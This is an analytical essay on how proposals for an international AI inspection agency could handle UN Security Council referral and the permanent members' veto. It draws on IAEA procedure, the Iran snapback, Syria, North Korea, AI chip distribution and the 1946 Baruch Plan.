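# How proposals for an international AI agency handle Security Council enforcement

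## How an inspection agency refers a violation to the Security Council

An "IAEA for AI" is a proposed international body that would inspect or verify the development of artificial intelligence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with civilian nuclear material. Proposals for one vary. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) names Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, among those who have looked to the IAEA as a model.

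The IAEA, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that states which have promised not to build nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. If a state breaks that promise, the agency can only withdraw its own help and the privileges of membership. For anything stronger, it must report the state to the United Nations Security Council, the fifteen-member body that can order sanctions or authorise force. Each of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a substantive resolution by voting against it. Since the United States and China also lead in AI, anyone who wants to copy the IAEA has to decide whether to keep, change or remove the Council's role. The case of Iran has tested most parts of the nuclear referral procedure.

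### From the inspectors to the Board

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires these states to accept IAEA inspections under safeguards agreements. Two provisions of the agency's founding Statute govern what happens when an inspection finds a violation.

Article III.B.4 of the IAEA's Statute is the broader one. If the agency's work raises questions "within the competence of the Security Council", the agency must notify the Council, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Article XII.C of the Statute deals with violations proper, and it lays down a sequence:

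1. The inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors.
3. The Board decides whether noncompliance has occurred. If it makes this noncompliance finding, it calls on the state to put matters right "forthwith".
4. The Board reports the noncompliance to all the agency's members, to the Security Council and to the UN General Assembly. The report to the Council is the referral.

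The inspectors supply the evidence, and a body of governments decides whether it shows a violation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a Board of 35 states. Thirteen hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Each state has one vote, and a simple majority of those present and voting decides most questions. No state has a veto, so a referral can pass even if Russia and China both vote against it, as happened in September 2026.

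The Board's discretion over referral is less clear than the text of Article XII.C suggests. The article says the Board "shall" report noncompliance, so the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP (2022) treats the report as a duty; it counted six cases of noncompliance up to June 2022. But the sentence that creates this duty sets no deadline. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, a study of the procedure, says the Board may make the finding, the demand and the report together or one after another. In practice, the report can come long after the finding. The Board found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025 but left the timing and content of its report for later, and the report went to New York fifteen months after the finding.

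Under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, the Board can refer Iran to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. The Board does not have to prove that Iran is building a bomb. A state that keeps inspectors out can therefore be referred even if nobody knows what they would have found.

If the state still does not comply, the agency's Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials the agency supplied, and the General Conference can suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These measures put much less pressure on a government that has decided it wants a weapon than on one that wants help with its power reactors.

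### How the Council votes and what it can order

A referral only puts a case before the Security Council. To take any further action, the Council must vote under Article 27 of the UN Charter, which gives each of its fifteen members one vote. Procedural decisions need nine votes in favour, while all other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

Read literally, those words would require all five permanent members to vote yes. In practice, the Council has never treated an abstention as a veto. In 2020, for example, resolution 2504 passed with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining, a case discussed in *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement will sit*, an article on Council procedure. A permanent member that dislikes a measure but does not want to be seen blocking it can therefore abstain.

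The veto does not apply to procedural votes, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024). Nine members can put an item on the agenda and hold a meeting even if all five permanent members object, but they cannot order any action over those objections.

Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions about the peaceful settlement of disputes, under Chapter VI of the Charter and one paragraph of Article 52. The requirement does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, which contains the Council's powers of compulsion, so a permanent member may vote on, and veto, coercive measures against itself.

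Under Chapter VII, the Council first determines that a situation threatens or breaches the peace, or amounts to aggression. It may then order measures short of force, or authorise force, and its orders bind every UN member. Wasil and colleagues list trade restrictions, travel bans and asset freezes among the usual sanctions. They add that each government has to implement the sanctions at home and report back to the UN. The Council has no customs officers of its own, so the effect of its sanctions depends on how well states carry them out.

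States cannot appeal a Security Council veto to the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and none has a veto. Since 2022, the Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it. The debate requires the vetoing state to explain itself in public but does not override the veto, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

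### Iran: referral, sanctions and the deal of 2015

In 2002 an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed nuclear work that the Iranian government had kept secret. IAEA inspectors investigated, and the agency concluded that Iran had violated its obligations. The agency's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council first passed a resolution requiring Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with the agency. When Iran did not comply, the Council passed several sanctions resolutions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. One of them, resolution 1737 of 2006, also created a committee of Council members to oversee the sanctions.

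The procedure worked here as its founders intended, but only because no permanent member cast a veto. Russia and China could have blocked every one of those resolutions.

The sanctions helped persuade Iran to negotiate. In 2015 it agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions. The Council endorsed the deal that July in resolution 2231. According to the UN's record of the meeting, *7488th Meeting (AM)*, the Council would end its earlier sanctions once the IAEA had reported favourably, and would remove the Iranian nuclear question from its agenda after ten years.

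### Snapback: turning the veto round

If Iran broke the deal after the sanctions were lifted, the Council would ordinarily need a new resolution to restore them, and Russia or China could veto it. Resolution 2231 avoided this problem by changing the question on which the Council would vote.

Under paragraph 11 of the resolution, a state that took part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by Iran. Unless the Council adopted a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief within thirty days of the notice, the old sanctions returned without any further decision. This mechanism became known as "snapback".

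Under this arrangement, permanent members could still use their veto, but only to bring sanctions back, by blocking the resolution that would continue sanctions relief. A permanent member that opposed the sanctions could not veto their return. It could keep the relief in place only if the resolution received nine votes and no other permanent member vetoed it.

Snapback also removed the need for the IAEA's Board to find a violation. The British representative told the Council in September 2025, according to the UN's account of the meeting, that the process required only a notification by one participant in the deal. France did cite IAEA reports as evidence that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits.

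The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, but in 2020 it tried to start snapback. It argued in a letter to the Council (UN, 2020) that it still counted as a participant because resolution 2231 named "the United States", and that this gave it a fixed right to do so. Most Council members rejected the argument, and the UN did not restore its sanctions.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, had better standing when they gave notice in August 2025. They also had little time, because resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Four members supported it (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine opposed it and two abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal's timetable by six months, which failed by the same vote,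 according to the UN's record. Both proposals fell well short of the nine votes needed to pass, so no veto decided the outcome. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported that the sanctions were due back at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September. The UN Secretariat treated them as in force from then on.

Russia did not accept the snapback. After the vote on the extension, its representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025), a statement that the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the United States made to the IAEA Board that November, describes six Council resolutions, which include a ban on all uranium enrichment, as back in force and binding on every UN member. Russia and China still maintain that the notice was invalid and that the Council finished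 with the Iranian nuclear question when resolution 2231 expired.

Snapback worked as its drafters intended, and the sanctions returned over the objection of two permanent members. But it could not make those two members carry out the sanctions, or protect the bodies that oversee them, which still depended on ordinary Council decisions. Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, found that a year later the restored committee had no chair or panel of experts. The UN Secretary-General had proposed experts, but they were never approved.

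The panel's mandate was due to lapse in September 2026, so the United States drafted a resolution to extend it for a year. On 17 September, eleven members voted for the draft and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it. In June, the same count had been enough to hold a Council meeting on the committee's work over Russia's objection, because that vote was procedural and could not be vetoed, according to the UN's record. The sanctions remain in effect, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), but no UN experts monitor them. France has said it will look for other ways to enforce them. One possibility is a monitoring team formed by willing states outside the Council, as happened after Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel in March 2024.

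Snapback is only a limited remedy for the veto. All five permanent members had to accept it beforehand, in 2015, when each wanted the deal for its own reasons. It could restore only sanctions the Council had already agreed on, and it had an expiry date. Still, it is a precedent for permanent members binding themselves in advance, and it succeeded in the narrow sense that matters most here, because the sanctions returned in law even though two permanent members opposed them.

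### The referral of September 2026

Meanwhile, the ordinary procedure resumed. Iran had refused inspectors access to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The IAEA could no longer account for a stockpile it had estimated at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The Board repeated its noncompliance finding in June 2026, and on 9 September it voted to refer Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years. Twenty-three states voted in favour. China, Russia and Niger voted against, eight states abstained, and one could not vote because it had not paid its dues, diplomats told the Associated Press (*UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, ABC News, 2026).

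Iran disputes the finding. Its foreign ministry argued that the attacks had kept inspectors out and that a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis. The argument about the attacks has some force, since inspectors can hardly work in a place under attack, but it does not explain why Iran has also withheld updated reports on its material.

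The Council met on the referral on 27 October. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, asked Iran for immediate access, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any sanctions. As in 2006, inspectors reported, the Board found noncompliance and the case went to the Council. The Statute and the Charter had not changed materially since then, but Russia and China now took a different view of Iran and of the states accusing it.

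### Syria's chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose founders modelled it on the IAEA, verifies a treaty that bans chemical weapons outright. It can inspect any member state, in some cases at twelve hours' notice, but like the IAEA it depends on the Security Council and individual governments for serious penalties.

In 2021, after inspections, the OPCW's members found Syria in violation of the treaty and suspended some of its rights in the organisation. They could do this on their own, but stricter measures required the Security Council. Wasil recounts that opponents there blocked such measures and Russia pledged its support to Syria.

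Wasil also describes a case in which the accused was a permanent member. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council and faced American sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation into the allegation, so it seems a case can fail well before anyone needs to veto it.

### Four questions for any proposal

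Anyone who proposes an IAEA for AI has to settle the points on which these cases turned, even if only by leaving them blank:

1. Who decides that a state has broken the rules? It was a majority of the Board in Vienna, but a single participant under snapback.
2. Where does the case go then? The drafters of a treaty can send it to the Security Council, to a body of their own making or straight to the member governments.
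3. What happens if a permanent member objects? The answer depends on whether penalties need a vote to begin or a vote to stop them.
4. What works without the Council? The OPCW could suspend Syria, and willing states could monitor sanctions on North Korea, with no resolution from New York.

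## Why the veto is a larger problem for AI than for nuclear inspection

In disputes over Iran and Syria, permanent members used their position to shield another state. Under an AI agreement, the state accused of a violation would more likely be a permanent member itself. The United States and China build nearly all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. An agreement would have to restrain those two before anyone else, but each can veto Security Council action against itself. The Council could therefore punish only states that matter less to frontier AI.

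### Where frontier AI and its chips are

Developers train frontier models on very large numbers of specialised chips, so the location of the chips is a rough guide to who could break an agreement. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated their location in several ways. The delivery figures and the American ownership figure in the table come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, updated in November 2026. The Chinese ownership figure comes from its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and the cluster figures come from an older Epoch AI dataset.

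| Share of the world's AI computing power | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered since 2022, by destination | 72% | about 10% |
| Owned at the end of 2025 | 71% (five companies alone) | just over 5% |
| In known chip clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |

The delivery figures leave about 18 per cent for everyone else, including the other three permanent members. The American lead is also growing. The United States took 78 per cent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

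The Chinese figures are less certain. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. No one has a full map of the other chips either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips.

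China is much closer to the United States in models than in chips. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American frontier developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an Epoch AI finding cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). If the United States stopped and China did not, the American lead could disappear within a year, so neither government is likely to accept limits it cannot see enforced on the other.

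### What the nuclear-weapon states kept

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less of the great powers. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that qualify are also the Council's five permanent members. They may keep their nuclear weapons, but Article I forbids them to hand any over or to help other states "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. Article VI obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, but it sets no date and provides no inspectors. The treaty's compulsory inspections apply only to the other members, while the five choose which civilian sites to open to the IAEA.

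A permanent member cannot break the rule that the IAEA mainly polices, because the rule was written for other states. The five permanent members also have a reason to enforce it, since each new nuclear state reduces their advantage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that a broad AI agreement will find similar support until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

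The veto is a larger problem for AI because a treaty that addresses the race between the United States and China has to bind both countries, and each can veto enforcement by the Security Council. A treaty copied from the nuclear bargain would let those two keep frontier AI while everyone else gave it up, and the Council could enforce that ban much as it has enforced the nuclear one. Other states would resent this, as states without nuclear weapons have long resented the original. More seriously, it would leave the race between the two leaders untouched, and that race is one of the main dangers an agreement is supposed to remove. The nuclear equivalent of a treaty that binds both leaders would have required the Council's five permanent members to disarm on a timetable, under inspection, and referred any failure to a body where each of them had a veto.

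The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for binding the permanent members equally, because it requires every state that joins to destroy its stocks under inspection. Russia and the United States had the largest stocks. Russia announced that it had finished destroying its stocks in 2017, and the United States did so in 2023. Both missed the treaty's final deadline of 2012, and the Council punished neither. But they were giving up weapons that their armed forces no longer much wanted, and neither Washington nor Beijing sees AI that way.

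Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, observes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while tests of an AI system can show that it has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A government accused over AI would therefore often have a credible technical reason to dispute the finding, which would make a veto easier to cast.

The two systems also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. The nuclear treaty has survived the arrival of four more nuclear states: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), treats even one superintelligence built outside the agreement as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that comparison is accepted, enforcement has to work the first time, against anyone. The veto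 is a much smaller objection for people who expect AI to do its harm gradually, because they can accept a Council that acts late and selectively.

### What the case studies found

Wasil and colleagues examined five agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses. They conclude that when an agency depends on an outside body for enforcement, a deadlock in that body also blocks enforcement, and their main example is Syria. They do not propose a replacement for the Security Council. They leave the designers of an AI agency to decide what the agency may do on its own authority and how far it will rely on the Council and on individual governments.

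The case studies also show permanent members breaking or obstructing agreements without needing the veto. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows a state to complain to the Security Council about a violation. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, ran a secret weapons programme from 1973 to 1991 that employed more than 50,000 people and produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox. The convention had no inspectors, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme from defectors. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, makes every decision by consensus. Russia has used that rule to block updates to the control lists, and the other members cannot expel it.

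Because the United States and China lead in AI, Wasil and colleagues suggest that a broad AI agreement might give the leading states permanent seats or extra decision-making power. This would make those states more likely to join, but it would also recreate the veto problem inside the new agency unless that power excluded decisions about their own compliance.

Several papers from 2026 restate the point about the veto. Rost writes that the IAEA cannot enforce anything independently of a Council where veto holders can protect "allies or partners". *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) adds that veto holders can also protect themselves. It calls for AI governance that prevents this, but the institutions it designs are for universities, funders and conferences rather than states. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an IAEA for AI would,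 like the original, depend on its members' consent and have no power to enforce anything alone. These papers draw on the same few nuclear cases, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. But the argument depends little on such evidence, because it follows from the Charter's voting rule and the location of the chips.

### When Washington and Beijing agree: North Korea

The best counterargument is that the Council has sometimes acted firmly, even against a permanent member's ally. China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961. In October 2006, five days after North Korea announced its first nuclear test, China still voted for resolution 1718, which banned trade in major weapons and in nuclear and missile goods. The Council tightened the sanctions after later tests. In 2017 it prohibited exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, capped imports of refined oil and ordered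 other states to send North Korean workers home. All these votes were unanimous.

A permanent member shields an ally from Security Council enforcement only while it thinks doing so is worth the trouble. When North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, China had more to lose by protecting its neighbor. An ally that trained a forbidden AI system might embarrass its patron in the same way, particularly if the patron also feared the system.

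The Security Council was slow to sanction North Korea. When the IAEA's Board first referred the country in 1993, the Council only asked it to cooperate, and China abstained. A second referral, in February 2003, produced no resolution. The Council imposed sanctions in 2006, when North Korea already had the bomb, and they have not made it disarm. The major powers' agreement on sanctions had ended by May 2022, when Russia and China vetoed a new round that the other thirteen members supported.

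Security Council enforcement of the kind used against North Korea could work well for AI when no permanent member protects the state that breaks the agreement. It may also become more useful over time. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall, which would let more states break an agreement, and Washington and Beijing could have a common interest in stopping them. The North Korean precedent doesn't help against the United States or China, because it depended on both of them voting yes or at least abstaining.

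### Sanctions by willing states

Governments do not need the Council's permission to stop trading with a violator. The United States imposed its own sanctions on Russia over chemical weapons in Ukraine, and when Russia blocked the Wassenaar lists, other members adopted export controls outside the arrangement. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests a similar approach for AI, in which serious violations would go to a multilateral enforcement body and participating states could respond with export controls and by cutting the violator off from shared computing power.

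An agency's finding helps even if the Security Council never acts on it. In the Russian case there was no such finding. Wasil and colleagues record that the OPCW called the evidence before it "insufficiently substantiated". Other governments had to decide whether to believe Washington. A finding by international inspectors would give those governments a better reason to join in, and would give their courts and exporters a better reason to cooperate.

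The effect of the sanctions depends on how much the target relies on the states imposing them. A small state that wants to build large data centres needs foreign chips, and losing them would probably stop it. The same is true of an ally of a permanent member, unless its patron makes up the loss. Sanctions would affect the permanent members themselves unequally. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors. The United States and its partners could do real damage to a Chinese AI programme, but a threat to exclude the United States from shared computing power would have little effect because it already has most of the world's supply. An agreement that relied on willing states for enforcement could therefore be enforced against China much more easily than against the United States, although both are essential members. China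 would presumably take this into account when deciding whether to sign.

### The General Assembly

The Assembly cannot overturn a veto, but it can take up the same subject. It claimed this role in the "Uniting for Peace" resolution of November 1950, when the Soviet Union was blocking Council action on Korea. If disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting on a threat to the peace, the Assembly may recommend collective measures to all UN members. It can recommend force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and a prohibited training run would hardly count as either. An emergency session can be called by nine Council members in a procedural vote or by a majority of UN members. The recommendation needs two-thirds of those voting and is not binding.

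States have used the General Assembly against permanent members, with mixed results. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed a Council resolution on Israel's attack on Egypt, which they were about to join. The Assembly demanded a ceasefire and set up a peacekeeping force, and within two months both had withdrawn. American pressure on the pound was a major reason. In March 2022 the Assembly voted by 141 to 5 to demand that Russia leave Ukraine, but Russia stayed. An Assembly recommendation seems to move a great power when a stronger one backs it. In AI, China is the only state with much leverage over the United States, and the United States is nearly the only one with much leverage over China, so a vote against either would add legitimacy to pressure that its rival was already applying.

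The General Assembly is probably most useful against an ally of a permanent member of the Security Council, because the permanent member has only one vote there. After Russian vetoes on Syria, the Assembly created a body in December 2016 to collect evidence of serious crimes committed there. The body could not prosecute anyone, but no permanent member could veto its creation. If an AI agency's inspectors lost the Council's backing, the Assembly might provide investigators in the same way. The Assembly adds little against a state that no permanent member protects, since the Council is free to act.

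Under resolution 76/262 of April 2022, the General Assembly now debates every veto, but the debate cannot overturn it. The first debate, that June, concerned the Chinese and Russian vetoes of sanctions on North Korea. Both states defended their votes, and the sanctions stayed blocked. The Assembly may in principle recommend measures after such a debate.

### Agreements between two permanent members

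The START treaties, under which the United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons, did not rely on the Security Council. Each side inspected the other, and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus. If one side cheated, the other could stop complying too. Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in New START, the last of these treaties, in 2023. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas, but both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads.

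Wasil argues that an AI agreement need only last until researchers learn how to build advanced systems safely. Nobody knows how long that would take. A joint international laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years to work on it, depending largely on relations between the great powers. START inspections lasted comparably long, running with one gap from the mid-1990s until the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. But a state usually has years to respond if it catches its rival adding warheads, and may have months if it catches its rival training a forbidden model. Withdrawing from the agreement in response would not undo the training.

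## The Baruch Plan of 1946: an agency whose penalties no state could veto

On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly had created that January. Under the plan, an international agency would own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The plan never came into force, but people who want an international body to control AI still cite it.

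### What Baruch proposed

Baruch started from a report that a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had completed in March. The committee's advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did not believe that inspection alone could stop rival governments from cheating. If states ran their own dangerous plants, inspectors would have to work out what each one was really for. That would be unnecessary if only an international authority could lawfully run such plants, because anyone else running one would be breaking the rules.

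Baruch (1946) kept this reasoning in *The Baruch Plan*. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all atomic activity "potentially dangerous to world security" and would be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. It would license and inspect safer work, such as research reactors. The treaty would fix penalties in advance for having a bomb or the material for one, seizing the Authority's plants, obstructing its work, or running a dangerous project without its licence.

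Baruch then turned to the Security Council veto. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, though he limited the demand to atomic energy. He reasoned that a violation could leave little time for debate. A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need twelve months or less.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report had proposed no punishments. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, recounts that Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues unanimously opposed adding them. They thought the agency's role was to give warning. If a government seized the plant on its territory, the other members would have about a year to go to war before it had enough bombs to be a serious threat. Baruch thought a warning was not enough and wanted penalties that no state could veto. President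 Truman backed him, which reversed American policy. During the UN Charter negotiations, the United States had wanted a veto so that the Council could not order American forces into action without its consent.

Baruch left the Council in place. Under a later American memorandum, the Council would decide how to respond to serious violations, but without the veto. It could enforce the Authority's lesser decisions as procedural matters, which no permanent member can veto.

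### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), which proposed to ban the bomb first and work out the controls later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that, under the draft, states would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violators under domestic law. Two committees under the Security Council would oversee compliance and the exchange of information. Gromyko insisted on the veto throughout, saying it "should be retained in any circumstances" (The Press, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, 1946).

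He explained his objection in February 1947, in a speech recorded in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947). He agreed that the Council should punish violators. But Article 27 of the Charter required the five permanent members to be unanimous on sanctions, and he argued that abandoning this rule would undermine the UN. He also complained that the American clause assumed the great powers would be the most likely violators.

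He was right about that assumption. Wu writes that American officials expected violations to come from the Soviet Union or one of its allies, and that frequent Soviet vetoes in the Council's first months had strengthened this view. The Soviet Union also had a practical reason to keep the veto. Of the eleven states on the Council that February, only Poland was a reliable Soviet ally, so without a veto the Soviet Union would probably lose almost any vote on its own conduct.

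On 30 December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the abstentions as an effective veto, since no control treaty could work without the Soviet Union. The Security Council sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947, and in May 1948 the Commission reported a stalemate. A month later the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution endorsing the Commission's work. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb by the time the talks ended in November 1949.

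### Why the plan failed

The veto clause drew criticism at once. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who had applauded Baruch were calling it "unrealistic" in private. Wu considers the clause a major obstacle but attributes much of the trouble to relations between the great powers. She cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, who wrote a history of the postwar arms talks and believed the clause let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", by defending the Charter instead of arguing about how to control atomic energy.

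Bechhoefer also thought the United States had missed an opening in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed that the control agency could take some decisions by majority vote. Discussing that offer would have moved the argument from the Council's veto to the agency's powers, a much less sensitive subject. Wu blames Baruch's stubbornness for the refusal, although Baruch had resigned in January 1947.

Zaidi and Dafoe, following the historian Gregg Herken, think the veto was probably "strategically worthless", because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would be the threat of war, whatever the Council's voting rules. This seems right for the Soviet Union. The no-veto clause could have mattered more against a small state with a permanent member as its patron, but hardly anyone was worried about small states in 1946.

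The two governments disagreed more about the order of the steps. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after a system of control was working. The American plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have exposed Soviet secrets while the Americans gave up little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have abandoned the process partway through without losing much. The Soviet draft had the opposite fault, because it would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check that others were not building them. A speaker in a later UN General Assembly debate objected that the draft had no effective means of enforcing its ban.

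Mistrust made both problems worse. There is good evidence that neither side expected to agree. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the US administration had given up hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. They think the Soviet Union also wanted propaganda, as well as information about the American bomb programme. They cite the historian Shane Maddock, who takes the harsher view that Baruch designed his plan as a propaganda ploy. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an introduction to archival documents, describes Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, as following the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable.

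Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They warn that historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy, so it is uncertain how much each cause mattered on the Soviet side. Still, the plan would probably have failed even without the veto clause. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the failure to governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That explanation covers both the Soviet refusal to open its territory and the American refusal to disarm first.

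### Lawful ways round the veto

Anyone who revives the plan has to answer Gromyko's legal objection. Amending the Charter would answer it completely, but Article 108 requires ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, so any permanent member can block an amendment. The UN has amended the Charter before, notably in 1965 to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen, but it has never removed the veto.

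The American memorandum tried to avoid an amendment by arguing that the plan left the principle of unanimity intact, because states would join freely and the exemption covered only atomic energy. Permanent members can promise not to use their veto in certain cases, but if one of them broke that promise, the resolution would still fail under Article 27. The other members could accuse it of violating the treaty, but they could not make the Council act. The Iran deal's snapback handled this better, because sanctions returned unless the Council voted to stop them.

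States can also create a separate body with its own voting rules, as they did with the IAEA's Board. At least one draft AI treaty would give the permanent members seats on such a body but no veto. The members could agree in advance to stop trading with a violator or to refuse it chips.

A separate body's rules bind only the states that join it. Under Article 103 of the Charter, members' duties to the UN override their duties under any other treaty, so a conflicting order from the Council would prevail. The Charter also allows force only in self-defence or with the Council's authority. Article 51 permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the United States suggested in its memorandum that the treaty might define an attack to include some of the steps that lead up to one. That definition was already a stretch for the seizure of a bomb plant, and it would be harder to justify for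 a training run, which may have no military purpose.

### The campaign for a Baruch Plan for AI

*An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, by the activist Rufo Guerreschi, blames the veto for the plan's failure in 1946 and proposes a similar authority for AI. It describes the original as a body of eleven states, including the five permanent members, that would have worked without a veto. But Baruch's speech removed the veto only for punishments and did not say who would govern the Authority.

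Guerreschi's main proposal in 2024 was for a few states to call a constituent assembly outside the Security Council to write the treaty, with no state able to veto the text. Richer, more populous and more powerful states would have more votes, at least for a fixed number of years. He considered the permanent members' approval important and perhaps essential, but wanted it to come at the end of the process rather than the beginning. His precedent was the American constitution. Five states met at Annapolis in 1786, a convention drafted the text the next year, and nine states and eventually all thirteen ratified it.

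An assembly of this kind would be lawful and could stop one government from blocking a draft early, but it could not bind a government that refused to sign. The American precedent has the same weakness. Rhode Island held out until 1790 and gave in only after the US Senate had voted to cut off its trade, and the United States and China are much harder to pressure than Rhode Island was.

The campaign has since shifted its focus towards Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) announced the new group and called for a "radical treaty-making process". By 2026 Guerreschi was arguing that a perfect treaty signed by a hundred nations would not matter without the United States and China, and that the decision lay with their two leaders. The Coalition, which spends about $7,500 a month, now holds private consultations in Washington. It says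 it has working channels to four of the twelve people it believes could sway Trump.

This is a more realistic view of who has to agree, but it gives up most of the assembly's purpose. If Washington and Beijing lead the drafting, they will also write the enforcement clause, and each will have the same reason to keep a veto as the United States had in 1945. Guerreschi also lists well-known people who have invoked the Baruch Plan for AI without joining his coalition, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who called it "an important avenue to explore", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their interest shows that the idea has respectable support, but it doesn't show that anyone has solved the veto problem.

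### An international monopoly on advanced AI

The political scientists Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) make a more careful case for returning to the ideas of 1946. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, they say that an "International Monopoly" should be considered again, in which one international body would control the most advanced AI, probably by controlling the supply of advanced chips. The body might also keep its training methods secret.

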